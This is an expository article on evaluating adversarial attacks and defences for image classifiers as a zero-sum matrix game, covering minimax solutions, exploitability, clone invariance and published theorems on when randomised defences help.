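# Evaluating attacks and defences in adversarial robustness as a zero-sum matrix game

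## Attacks and defences as a two-player matrix game

Adversarial robustness is the part of machine learning that deals with inputs an opponent has altered on purpose. In the standard case, image classification, an attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier then gives it a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure that produced it an attack. A defence is anything a designer does to the classifier, or around it, to resist attacks, such as training it on adversarial examples or randomly transforming each input before classification.

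Attackers work under a limit, because an attacker who could change an image freely could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition. For an input x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, a distance measure d and a perturbation limit ε, the attacker may submit any valid input z with d(x, z) ≤ ε. This z is an adversarial example if the classifier's top-scoring class for it is not c. The distance is usually based on an lp norm. Under the l∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel value, and under the l2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common setting is l∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark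 for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this limit is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors catch almost all the images that a standard attack produces under it.

Most attacks use gradients to find z. The best-known, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, projecting the result back inside the limit after each move. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the defended system handles correctly.

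That share describes one attack against one defence, and it can mislead badly when read as a property of the defence alone. Croce and Hein tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, whose output scores were so large that nearly all its gradients rounded to zero. PGD had almost no gradients to use, so the model looked robust. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of its robustness. As a remedy, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no parameters to tune. On more than 50 published models, it cut the robust accuracy of 13 by over 10%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack as the basis for a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, but they still invite attacks designed for the particular defence, because a new defence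 can overfit to any fixed test.

### The payoff matrix

Robust accuracy depends on both the defence and the attack, so it can be recorded in a payoff matrix M with m defences as rows and n attacks as columns. The cell Mᵢⱼ holds the robust accuracy of defence i against attack j. The defender picks a row to maximise this value, and the attacker picks a column to minimise it.

Each column of the matrix is an attack strategy, which Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, define as an algorithm together with the defence, or set of defences, it targets. The attacker may therefore compute a perturbation against one defence and then meet another. This mismatch matters because adversarial examples often fail to transfer. In their CIFAR-10 tests, perturbations made for one defence fooled the others only 21.62% of the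 time on average. In a leaderboard that reruns the same algorithm on every model, by contrast, each perturbation is computed against the model it is tested on. Solving such a table as a game assumes an odd attacker, who must choose an algorithm without knowing the defence but sees the defence before computing the perturbation.

We use the following invented example throughout. We can read A1 as an attack computed against defence D1, and A2 as one computed against D2.

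| | A1 | A2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 20% | 70% | 45% | 20% |
| D2 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

A pure strategy is a single row or column. If the defender must commit to one, D2 is the better choice, with a guarantee of 40%. But no pair of pure strategies is stable. If the defender plays D2, the attacker plays A2. The defender then prefers D1, which keeps 70% against A2, so the attacker switches to A1 and the defender returns to D2. The cycle resembles the history of the field, in which researchers break each defence with an attack made for it and then propose another defence.

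A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, p = (p₁, …, pₘ) for the defender and q = (q₁, …, qₙ) for the attacker. When both mix, the expected robust accuracy is the sum of pᵢMᵢⱼqⱼ over all cells, written pᵀMq. The defender draws a defence at random for each input. The attacker may know the probabilities but must fix the perturbation before the draw. The guarantee holds for one attempt at a time, so it does not cover an attacker who can resubmit the same image until a favourable draw comes up. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, rule out repeated queries in their version of the game. They argue that this is reasonable for tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where one failed attempt may expose the attacker.

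### The minimax theorem and the linear program

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, for every matrix with finitely many rows and columns,

max over p of (min over q of pᵀMq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀMq).

On the left, the defender announces a mixture and the attacker responds knowing it. On the right, the attacker goes first. The order matters when the players use pure strategies, and in the example the defender gets 40% when moving first and 70% when moving second. If both players can use mixed strategies, the order makes no difference, and the result either way is the value of the game, v(M). A pair of mixtures that attains this value is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own mixture.

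The proof of von Neumann's theorem relies on the payoff being linear in each player's probabilities. This holds when the defender draws one of several trained networks at random, but not when the defender trains a single network on a blend of attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the theorem stops applying once the defender may choose network weights freely. Determining whether equilibria exist over all classifiers requires separate proofs.

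For a finite matrix, linear programming finds the defender's mixture. The unknowns are the m probabilities and a guaranteed payoff v:

maximise v

subject to p₁M₁ⱼ + p₂M₂ⱼ + … + pₘMₘⱼ ≥ v for every attack j = 1, …, n,

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ = 1, and pᵢ ≥ 0 for every defence i.

Each attack contributes one inequality. Mixed attacks need no inequalities of their own, because the payoff against a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs against its component attacks and can't fall below the lowest of them. The attacker solves the dual problem: minimise w subject to Mᵢ₁q₁ + … + Mᵢₙqₙ ≤ w for every defence i, with q a probability distribution. The two programs have the same optimal value, by von Neumann's theorem. Rathbun and colleagues solve their measured games this way. Standard algorithms solve such programs in time polynomial in the size of the table.

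The two-by-two case needs only a pencil. Let p be the probability of D1. Expected accuracy against A1 is then 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, and against A2 it is 0.7p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.3p. The first expression falls as p grows and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is highest where they cross:

0.8 − 0.6p = 0.4 + 0.3p, which gives p = 4/9.

At that point both equal 8/15, or 53.3%. The defender should use D1 with probability 4/9 and D2 with probability 5/9, and no attack in the table can then push expected accuracy below 53.3%. This is 13.3 percentage points above the worst-case accuracy of the best single defence, even though one of the two defences looks poor on its own.

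Let q be the probability that the attacker plays A1. D1 keeps 0.2q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.5q and D2 keeps 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.4q. Setting these equal gives q = 1/3, so the attacker plays A1 a third of the time and A2 two thirds of the time, which holds either defence to 53.3%.

These equations are the indifference conditions. Each player mixes so that the other gets the same expected payoff from every strategy in the other's support, the set of pure strategies played with positive probability. This shortcut works only if the supports are guessed correctly. If D2 kept 75% against A2 instead of 40%, it would beat D1 in both columns. The equation for q would then give a negative number, and the correct solution would be D2 alone, with a value of 75%. The linear program finds the correct supports without guessing.

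### Regret and exploitability

Solving a large or noisy game often gives only an approximate equilibrium, so the error needs to be reported. A player's regret is how much they would gain by switching to their best pure strategy while the opponent's mixture stays fixed. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, define the exploitability of a pair of mixtures as the larger of the two regrets, and a pair with exploitability at most ε is an ε-equilibrium. This ε measures accuracy and is unrelated to the perturbation limit. Other authors use the duality gap, which in a zero-sum game is the sum of the two regrets.

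Suppose both players in the example choose by tossing a fair coin. Expected accuracy is then the average of the four cells, 52.5%. D2 would keep 60% accuracy against the attacker's coin toss, so the defender's regret is 7.5 points. A1 would reduce accuracy to 50% against the defender's coin toss, so the attacker's regret is 2.5 points. Exploitability is 7.5 points and the duality gap is 10 points. The gap is also the width of an interval that contains the game's value, 53.3%, because the defender's coin toss guarantees at least 50% and the attacker's allows at most 60%. Anyone who knows the matrix can run this check on a proposed pair of strategies, however it was found.

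Mixtures with low exploitability can still be far from the optimal ones. The coin-tossing defender's probability is only 5.6 percentage points from the optimal 4/9, but in a matrix whose rows are nearly alike, very different mixtures can be almost equally good.

### What the value adds to averages and worst cases

Published evaluations usually reduce a row of the table to its average over attacks or to its worst entry. In the example, D2 beats D1 both on average (60% to 45%) and in the worst case (40% to 20%), so it is the better choice if only one defence is wanted. D1 is still worth keeping if both can be run, because the two defences are weak against different attacks. Neither summary shows this, since each uses only one row at a time.

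The worst case, rather than the value of the game, is still the correct guarantee for a system that will run a single, fixed defence. Rathbun and colleagues apply the same measure to mixtures, scoring each randomised ensemble by its lowest accuracy under any single attack. The linear program above finds the mixture with the highest score.

AutoAttack's worst case is stricter because it counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose an attacker could try both A1 and A2 on every picture and keep whichever succeeded against D2. A1 fools D2 on 20% of the pictures and A2 on 60%. The share that survives both could be anywhere from 20%, if those sets don't overlap, to 40%, if one contains the other. You can't tell from the two matrix cells how much the sets overlap, so a combined attack like this is best measured separately and given its own column.

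The average has a different weakness, since it depends on which attacks the evaluator happened to collect. Adding a feeble attack A3, which leaves both defences at 90%, raises the averages to 60% for D1 and 70% for D2. With ten near-identical versions of A3, they reach 82.5% and 85%, although neither defence has improved. The value of the game stays at 53.3% because the attacker has no reason to play A3.

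Copies can also reverse a ranking. A2 is the weaker of the two original attacks on average, leaving 55% against A1's 50%. If A2 is listed twice, both defences average 53.3%, and if it is listed three times, D1 leads by 57.5% to 50%. The defences tie with two copies because averaging over one A1 and two copies of A2 weights the attacks 1/3 and 2/3, which is the attacker's optimal mixture. In the linear program, a copied column only repeats an existing inequality, so the set of feasible mixtures and the value don't change. The attacker's optimal mixture is no longer unique, though, because the 2/3 on A2 can go to either copy or be split between them.

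*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses this property as a general argument for scoring by equilibrium. In its example, agents A, B and C beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with a log-odds score of 4.6 for each win. Each agent's uniform average is zero. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to 1.15 and lowers A's to −1.15, although no agent has changed. The equilibrium splits C's original weight of a third equally between the two copies, and all the scores stay at zero. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the property clone invariance, meaning that adding a copy of a strategy leaves every rating unchanged. It matters for robustness work because many attacks are closely related. Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are variants of PGD, and all 11 attack algorithms that Sitawarin and colleagues ran are gradient-based.

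*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises a reasonable objection: a method that ignores copies gives the evaluator no way to mark some tasks as more important than others, and it may judge agents on only a few tasks even when data is plentiful. Balduzzi and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that their method takes control away from the user and is only as good as the strategies in the table. The objection seems right for ordinary benchmarks, where no adversary chooses the tasks. It has less force for attacks, because the opponent, not the evaluator, decides how often each attack comes. Still, a defender with good logs of the attacks that actually arrive would forecast next month's accuracy better by averaging over those logs than by using the game's value. The value is a floor on accuracy against an attacker who is free to choose any attack in the table.

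It also doesn't rank the defences that share the equilibrium. By the indifference conditions, D1 and D2 both score 53.3% against the attacker's optimal mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar tie when they re-evaluated 20 agents on 54 Atari games. Every agent in the support, including the human baseline, tied for first place, which suggested to them that the claimed superhuman performance was partly due to the choice of games. Such a tie means that the hardest mixture of tests can't separate the contestants, but it doesn't show that they are equally good.

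### What zero-sum assumes

The minimax theorem and the linear program both require a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. With robust accuracy as the payoff, this means that the attacker cares only about lowering that accuracy and the defender only about raising it. But real attackers also care about the cost of computing time and the risk of detection, and real defenders also care about accuracy on the ordinary pictures their customers send.

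Suppose A1 is expensive, and the attacker would pay for it only if it reduced accuracy by at least 30 more points. The attacker now minimises accuracy plus cost, so A1 counts as 50 against D1 and 110 against D2, while A2 still counts as 70 and 40. The attacker is indifferent when 110 − 60p = 40 + 30p, so the defender plays D1 with probability p = 7/9. The attacker's mixture stays at 1/3 and 2/3, because it depends only on the defender's payoffs, and expected accuracy is still 53.3%. However, the defender's new mixture no longer guarantees that accuracy. If the defender has misjudged the attacker's budget and the attacker always plays A1, accuracy falls to 33.3%.

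The order of moves also matters again. If the defender could first publish a mixture that plays D1 with probability just below 7/9, the attacker would do better with A2, and the defender would keep about 63.3%, ten percentage points above the equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, publishing first brings no such gain. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves for a network-security game that the equilibrium and commitment payoffs are equal when attacks cost nothing and the defender's payoff is the same negative multiple of the attacker's at every target.

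When attacking has a cost, the attacker may also choose not to attack, an option that an accuracy table doesn't include. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) studies attackers who corrupt the training data of a model that many vehicles train jointly. If the attack costs too much, the attacker never attacks. If attacking is profitable against an undefended system but not against a defended one, both sides randomise and the attacker's expected profit is zero.

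Some of these games can be solved as zero-sum games, because adding to one player's payoff a quantity that depends only on the other player's choice never changes what the first player should do. The expense of A1 depends only on the attacker's choice, so adding it to the defender's payoff gives a zero-sum matrix whose solution has the correct mixtures, although its value is no longer an accuracy. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, use an equivalence of this type for a defender who is also penalised for false alarms. They state that it requires the attacker to keep the reward from an attack even after detection, and to lose from detection exactly what the defender gains. That is plausible for a malicious app that earns money before a store removes it, but not for spam, which earns nothing once a filter has caught it.

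Where no such conversion exists, the game is general-sum, with a separate payoff matrix for each player. Lanier and colleagues treat cyber defence this way because the two sides value the same outcome differently. However, Marris and colleagues explain that equilibria of general-sum games are intractable to compute in general, and that a game may have several disconnected equilibria with no agreed way to choose between them. There may therefore be no single number to report.

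The most common complication is clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. A detector that rejects every picture as suspicious is 100% robust but useless. Rathbun and colleagues handle this by adding an "identity attack", a column in which the attacker leaves the input alone and this detector scores zero. The game stays zero-sum, but the fix is coarse. If D1 and D2 had clean accuracies of 90% and 75%, the identity column would be far above 53.3% in both rows, so the attacker would never play it, and D2's 15-point disadvantage on ordinary pictures would not affect the value. Sitawarin and colleagues list a similar loss on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where clean accuracy is 80.4% for an undefended model and 63.0% for the best adversarially trained one. A designer who cares about this difference can use a weighted sum of clean and robust accuracy as the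 payoff in every cell. The linear program runs as before, but the choice of weights is a judgement that the designer has to justify.

### Three ways a measured matrix can be wrong

Measured cells are noisy because each is an average over a finite set of inputs, whereas the analysis so far has treated them as exact. In a typical recent example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images, which gives each robust accuracy a standard error of up to about 1.6 percentage points. A solver that treats these averages as exact will favour attacks and defences that scored well by chance.

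Other cells of the matrix are unmeasured because the number of attack-defence pairs grows as m times n. When each pair needs many runs of a slow simulator, evaluators skip most pairs. Lanier and colleagues simulate only the cells that seem to matter for the equilibrium and use a learned model to predict the rest.

Finally, some attacks and defences are missing from the table. A missing attack can only make the computed value too high, and a missing defence can only make it too low. The error from a missing defence can be large. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a game with four defences, each trained against one of four attacks, had a value of 73.0%, while a single model trained against all four attacks scored over 90% against each.

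## Proofs about the game behind the matrix

A measured matrix contains only a few of the moves in a much larger game. In the full game, the defender can choose any classifier from an infinite class, such as all networks with a given architecture, and the attacker can choose any rule that moves each input by at most ε. Theorists usually state the payoff as adversarial risk, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so a risk of 75% means robust accuracy of 25%.

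### One attack for the test set or one per image

An attacker who picks a column in the matrix game runs the same attack on every image. In the full game the attacker may treat each image differently, which can lower the value even when there is only one defence. Suppose the test set has two images, and A1 breaks only the first and A2 only the second. Both cells are 50%, so the value of the matrix is 50%. Tossing a coin between the attacks doesn't help, because either attack breaks only one image. But an attacker who uses A1 on the first image and A2 on the second breaks both, which reduces accuracy to 0%.

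Choosing per image never hurts the attacker, whatever the matrix. Let sᵢⱼ(x) be 1 if defence i classifies image x correctly under attack j, and 0 otherwise, so that Mᵢⱼ is the average of sᵢⱼ(x) over the N test images. For a defender's mixture p, let aⱼ(x) be the sum of pᵢsᵢⱼ(x) over the defences, which is the probability that the mixture gets x right under attack j. For every image x and every attack k,

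min over j of aⱼ(x) ≤ aₖ(x).

Averaging both sides over the images preserves the inequality. Since it holds for every k, it holds for the attack with the lowest average:

average over x of (min over j of aⱼ(x)) ≤ min over k of (average over x of aₖ(x)).

The left side is the accuracy that a per-image attacker leaves, and the right side is the accuracy that p guarantees in the matrix game. The inequality holds for every p, so it still holds when each side is maximised over p, and the per-image value can't exceed v(M). For a given p, the two sides are equal only if a single attack is the worst one on every image.

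The gap can be nearly 100 percentage points. For example, if ten attacks each break a different tenth of the images, every cell is 90% but the per-image accuracy is 0%. An evaluator who has kept the results for each image can compute the per-image value with a linear program. The program maximises the average of v(x) over the images, subject to aⱼ(x) ≥ v(x) for every image and attack, so it has nN inequalities instead of n.

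The matrix value is appropriate when the attacker must choose one attack in advance. An attacker with copies of the defences can test every attack on every image before submitting anything, so the lower value is appropriate instead. Most of the theorems below assume this second kind of attacker and also allow any perturbation within the limit.

### Who sees the mixture and who sees the draw

By the minimax theorem, the defender in a finite zero-sum game loses nothing by publishing the probabilities of an optimal mixture. But if the attacker also sees which defence was drawn, they can choose the attack that works best against it. Expected accuracy is then the average of the rows' worst cases, weighted by p. This average can't exceed the largest of those worst cases, so mixing is no better than using the best single defence. In the running example, the equilibrium mixture's expected accuracy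 would be (4/9) × 20% + (5/9) × 40% = 31.1%, less than the 40% that D2 keeps on its own.

If the defender can instead identify the attack before choosing a defence, it keeps 70%, the same as when it moves second with pure strategies. The value of the same four-cell game is therefore 40%, 53.3% or 70%, depending on which player, if either, sees the other's choice before moving.

Most proofs about mixtures assume, like the matrix game, that the attacker knows the probability of each classifier but not which one will be drawn. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, state this assumption explicitly and use long-run average accuracy as the payoff. They contrast this setting with the threat model of Lucas and colleagues (2023), in which the attacker succeeds if the classifier makes at least one error in several independent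 attempts. If a mixture classifies a perturbed image correctly 80% of the time, the probability that it does so in all of ten attempts is about 11%, whereas a deterministic classifier that classifies the image correctly once will do so every time.

### No pure equilibrium when attacking has a cost

Some versions of the full game have stable pairs of pure strategies and others don't, which depends a good deal on the penalty for attacking. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a game with two classes. The defender picks a classifier that takes the sign of a continuous score, and the attacker, who knows the true labels, moves each point by at most ε.

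If the attacker has no penalty for moving points, a trivial pure equilibrium can exist. Suppose the classes follow two overlapping bell curves on a line, and the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary by the full ε. The best boundary stays where it was, so neither player can improve. But many of these moves are useless, because the point was too far from the boundary or was already misclassified. Pinot and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty λΩ from the attacker's payoff, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and Ω is either the share of points moved or the average distance of the moves.

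The game provably has no pure equilibrium under either penalty. The argument is easiest to follow for the penalty on the share of points moved. The attacker's best reply to a classifier is to push across the boundary any point close enough to cross it, and leave the rest where they are. No positive points then remain in the strip on the positive side of the boundary, so the defender's best reply is to label that strip negative. This shifts the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Adversarial training runs into the same difficulty, since a classifier that has learned to resist one attack is open to a different one.

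Pinot and colleagues also conclude that an attack designed for an unknown classifier is always strictly weaker than one tailored to a known classifier. This doesn't follow from the lack of an equilibrium alone, because in an infinite game the two orders of play can have the same value without an equilibrium if a player can approach the best strategy but never reach it.

Their second theorem builds a mixture that beats any given deterministic classifier h₁:

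1. Find the attacker's best reply φ to h₁.
2. Find the defender's best reply h₂ to φ.
3. Play h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α, where α is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ.

Suppose the penalty is λ = 0.3 per moved point and α = 0.8. Against h₁ alone, the attacker gained 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 from each point moved across the boundary. Such a move now fools h₁ but not h₂, so the attacker gains only 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The new classifier h₂ misclassifies some unmoved points near the old boundary, but each adds only 0.2 to the risk. The attacker has no reason to move a point just to fool h₂, because the 0.3 penalty would exceed the 0.2 gain.

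The theorem depends on the penalty. As λ approaches zero, the permitted α approaches 1, and at zero no α is permitted. The theorem also shows only that the penalised risk falls, so it doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy against an attacker who ignores the penalty.

### Equilibria when both sides randomise

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) removed the penalty and let both players randomise. In its opening example, the inputs lie on a line. Half are at 0 and have label −1. The other half are split equally between −1 and 1 and have label +1. The attacker may move each input by up to 1. The classifier f₁ outputs +1 only for inputs to the left of −1/2, and f₂ outputs +1 only for inputs to the right of 1/2.

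Against either classifier alone, the attacker can reduce accuracy to 0%. If the defender chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, accuracy rises to 25%. The inputs at −1 and 1 are still misclassified, because the attacker can move them to 0, where both classifiers answer −1. But the attacker can move an input that starts at 0 either left, which fools f₁, or right, which fools f₂, and can't do both. The attacker has to toss a coin too, because if it always moved those inputs right, a defender who knew this would use f₁ and get 50% accuracy.

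Their main theorem extends this balance to infinite classes of classifiers. It requires a loss that lies between 0 and some finite bound M and is upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that the loss at a point is never below the limit of losses at nearby points. The 0/1 error of a network with continuous activations qualifies, provided a score of exactly zero counts as an error. The input space must be one in which closed balls are compact, as they are in ordinary pixel space. Under these conditions,

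inf over μ of (max over Q of expected loss) = max over Q of (inf over μ of expected loss).

Here μ is the defender's distribution over classifiers, and Q is any distribution of data that the attacker can produce by moving each input, possibly at random, by at most ε without changing its label. The duality gap of the whole game, which is the difference between the two sides, is therefore zero. The defender also loses nothing by publishing the mixture in the infinite game.

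The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender may only be able to approach one, so the theorem guarantees δ-approximate equilibria for every δ > 0. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifier parameters is compact and the loss is also lower semicontinuous in them. The 0/1 error is generally not lower semicontinuous, since it jumps up to 1 when a score reaches zero. With a finite list of L classifiers, the defender has an optimal strategy because they minimise a continuous function over a closed set of probabilities. A game with a fixed set of measured defences and every allowed perturbation therefore has an exact equilibrium.

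Computing it is harder. Meunier and colleagues' method repeatedly finds an almost optimal attack on the current mixture and then adjusts the probabilities. After T rounds, the risk of the best mixture found is within 2δ + 2M√L/√T of the optimal risk on the sample, where δ now limits the error in each classifier's loss under the attack. With ten classifiers (L = 10) and M = 1, reducing the second term to 0.05 takes 16,000 rounds. Finding the attack is usually NP-hard, so the guarantee depends on an attack routine that may not exist in practice.

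They also replace the search for the worst perturbation with m random perturbations of each input, combined through a smooth approximation to the maximum with a parameter α, unrelated to the mixing probability above. For L classifiers, the sampling error is at most of order

M exp(M/α) √(log L / m)

with high probability. The smoothing adds an error of at most 2α|log C| + β, where C is the smallest probability that a random perturbation comes within β of the best attack. The two errors pull in opposite directions. Even if one random perturbation in a hundred were good enough, keeping 2α|log C| below 0.05 with M = 1 would make the exponential factor larger than 10⁸⁰. The bound shows that the method converges, but it can't tell anyone how many perturbations to sample. It also takes the N inputs as given, so it doesn't cover the error from measuring accuracy on a finite test set.

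### When randomising helps

In the example with f₁ and f₂, the defender needs to randomise only because it has no other classifiers. A rule that outputs +1 only when both f₁ and f₂ do would always output −1, because they never agree on +1. This rule never detects the positive class, but it keeps 50% accuracy under every attack, twice that of the coin toss.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, in every two-class problem without attack costs, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. Let g(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers +1, and let hₜ be the deterministic classifier that answers +1 whenever g(x) > t. Consider an input with label −1, and let g* be the highest value of g that the attacker can reach from it. The randomised classifier then errs with probability g*. The attacker can fool hₜ exactly when t is below g*,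 which also has probability g* if t is uniform between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for label +1 with the lowest reachable value. The risk of the randomised classifier is therefore the average risk of the classifiers hₜ over t, so at least one hₜ has a risk no higher than that of the randomised classifier.

For a mixture of networks, hₜ is a weighted vote with an adjustable threshold. For a classifier that adds random noise to its input, hₜ slightly generalises randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) also gives a general method for removing the randomness from classifiers that add noise to the input while retaining their performance.

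This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, because their game penalises the attacker for its moves. The attacker's best move then depends on the threshold t. An attacker who knows t can choose the least penalised move that beats it, but loses this advantage when t is random.

An earlier finite game by Dritsoula and colleagues shows the same effect in attack detection. The attacker chooses a behaviour v, earns a reward R(v) and incurs a penalty c if the defender detects it. The defender chooses which behaviours to flag and is penalised for false alarms on ordinary users. In most cases of interest the game has no pure equilibrium, because an attacker who knows a fixed rule can choose a behaviour that the rule doesn't flag.

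With 20 behaviours the defender can choose from 2²⁰ (1,048,576) classifiers, but Dritsoula and colleagues prove that it needs only the 21 threshold rules, each of which flags every behaviour with a reward above some level. Both players' payoffs depend on the defender's mixture only through the probability of detecting each behaviour. In equilibrium this probability never falls as the reward rises, at least among behaviours that ordinary users also show, and a mixture of thresholds can produce any such pattern. The weights on the thresholds follow from the attacker being indifferent between the behaviours it plays. If two of these have rewards of 10 and 13, and the attacker loses 10 when detected, the defender must detect the second with a probability 0.3 higher than the first. The defender has to mix thresholds to do this, because a single threshold detects each behaviour either always or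 never.

Randomising can also help without costs if the defender has a limited set of classifiers, as in a measured matrix. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure the benefit with the "matching penny gap", which for one image is the probability that the drawn classifier is vulnerable to some perturbation, minus the highest probability with which any single perturbation fools it. Averaged over the data, the gap equals the average risk of the mixture's members minus the risk of the mixture. A mixture therefore beats the best single classifier only if this average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. In the example with f₁ and f₂, both members have a risk of 100% and the gap is 25 points, all of it from the inputs at 0.

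Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that mixing finitely many two-class classifiers has no advantage over using a single classifier from the same class if the class's decision regions are closed under union and intersection. If the value of a measured two-class matrix is well above what its best row guarantees, an evaluator should therefore add some thresholded votes of the existing classifiers as new rows before concluding that the system needs randomness.

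*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) notes that earlier methods of building randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed. Even so, a randomised ensemble's adversarial risk can't exceed that of its worst member, because no single perturbation can do more damage than a separate worst perturbation for each member. An ordinary averaged ensemble lacks this guarantee, and Dbouk and Shanbhag construct two linear classifiers whose averaged ensemble has a higher adversarial risk than either of them. A voting rule can therefore be better or worse than the randomised ensemble it replaces, and the evaluator has to attack it separately.

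With three or more classes, randomness can help even when the defender may choose any classifier. Suppose three images with different labels sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2ε. The attacker can move any two images to their midpoint, but can't move all three to the same point. A deterministic classifier must give each midpoint a single label, so it can protect only one image, and its robust accuracy is 33.3%. A classifier that picks between the two neighbouring labels with equal probability at each midpoint has a robust accuracy of 50%, because it gets every image right half the time. This can't happen with two classes, because two of the three images would share a label and the classifier could protect both.

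*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) treats the multiclass case for discrete data as a set-packing problem, in which a deterministic classifier must choose sets that don't conflict. It identifies three structural conditions on the data that are necessary but not sufficient for randomising to help, so they can rule out a benefit for a given dataset but can't guarantee one. It also constructs distributions where randomising reduces the optimal risk significantly.

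### Pure equilibria in narrower games

Two familiar methods form an equilibrium if the defender can't change the classifier. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, fix a two-class classifier f and let each player add a perturbation of l2 length at most ε to the input. The attacker's perturbation may depend on the input. The defender must add the same vector v to every input, or draw v at random, because a real defender doesn't know the original input. Pal and Vidal also assume that the decision boundary looks flat from every data point, which holds if no data lie within 2ε of its curved parts.

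When the decision boundary is flat, the two perturbations contribute separately to the score, so the attacker's best move doesn't depend on the defender's perturbation v. That move is the fast gradient method, a single step of length ε straight towards the boundary. The defender's best reply is to find the vectors v that keep the largest share of inputs correctly classified against this step, and to draw one of them at random. That share is the robust accuracy at equilibrium. Always adding the same one of these vectors works equally well. Pal and Vidal call the random defence a form of randomised smoothing, although the usual form adds Gaussian noise that doesn't depend on the classifier.

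Pal and Vidal also bound the error from choosing v on n sample inputs. For inputs with d dimensions, the expected largest error in the estimated share, over all v, is at most 4√(d log n / n). For MNIST handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, and n = 10,000, this bound is 3.4, which is uninformative because the error in a share cannot exceed 1. They report that the error shrinks faster in experiments.

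An experiment on pairs of MNIST digits tested the equilibrium. Accuracy under the fast gradient method was 53.3% without the defence and 71.2% with it, while accuracy under PGD was 71.9% and 94.0%. When the fast gradient method faces the defence, neither player gains by switching, as the theorem predicts. However, these accuracies are for a flattened version of the network's decision boundary, which satisfies the key assumption by construction. They don't show that a single gradient step would beat PGD on the real, curved boundary.

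A pure equilibrium may also exist where ordinary adversarial training fails to find it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) analyses a linear classifier whose input features are independent given the label. Feature i has mean μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, and the attacker can shift each feature by at most ε. The payoff is a soft-margin training loss (the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights) rather than accuracy. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

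Suppose a feature has μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. If the classifier gives it a positive weight, the attacker shifts its mean to −0.01. Training on the shifted data produces a negative weight, and the attacker then shifts the mean to 0.03, which makes the weight positive again after retraining. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights on non-robust features never keep the same sign from one round to the next. With enough non-robust features and a large enough weight penalty, the classifier never converges.

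The equilibrium attack uses a smaller shift of exactly 0.01. This makes the feature's mean zero, so it no longer helps to predict the label. The defender's best reply is then to give the feature no weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier and that this classifier ignores all non-robust features.

In a simulation with 2,000 features, alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss directly, which is possible because the worst perturbation of a linear classifier has a simple formula, gave 70% on both. The failure depends on how much each side optimises before the other responds. In distinguishing the digits 0 and 1, the two methods had similar robust accuracy with one gradient step per round, but two more steps per round lowered alternating training's robust accuracy by almost 20 points.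 The proof assumes that each side finds its best reply in every round, so it applies more to training too long against a fixed set of adversarial examples than to training that refreshes them after every step.

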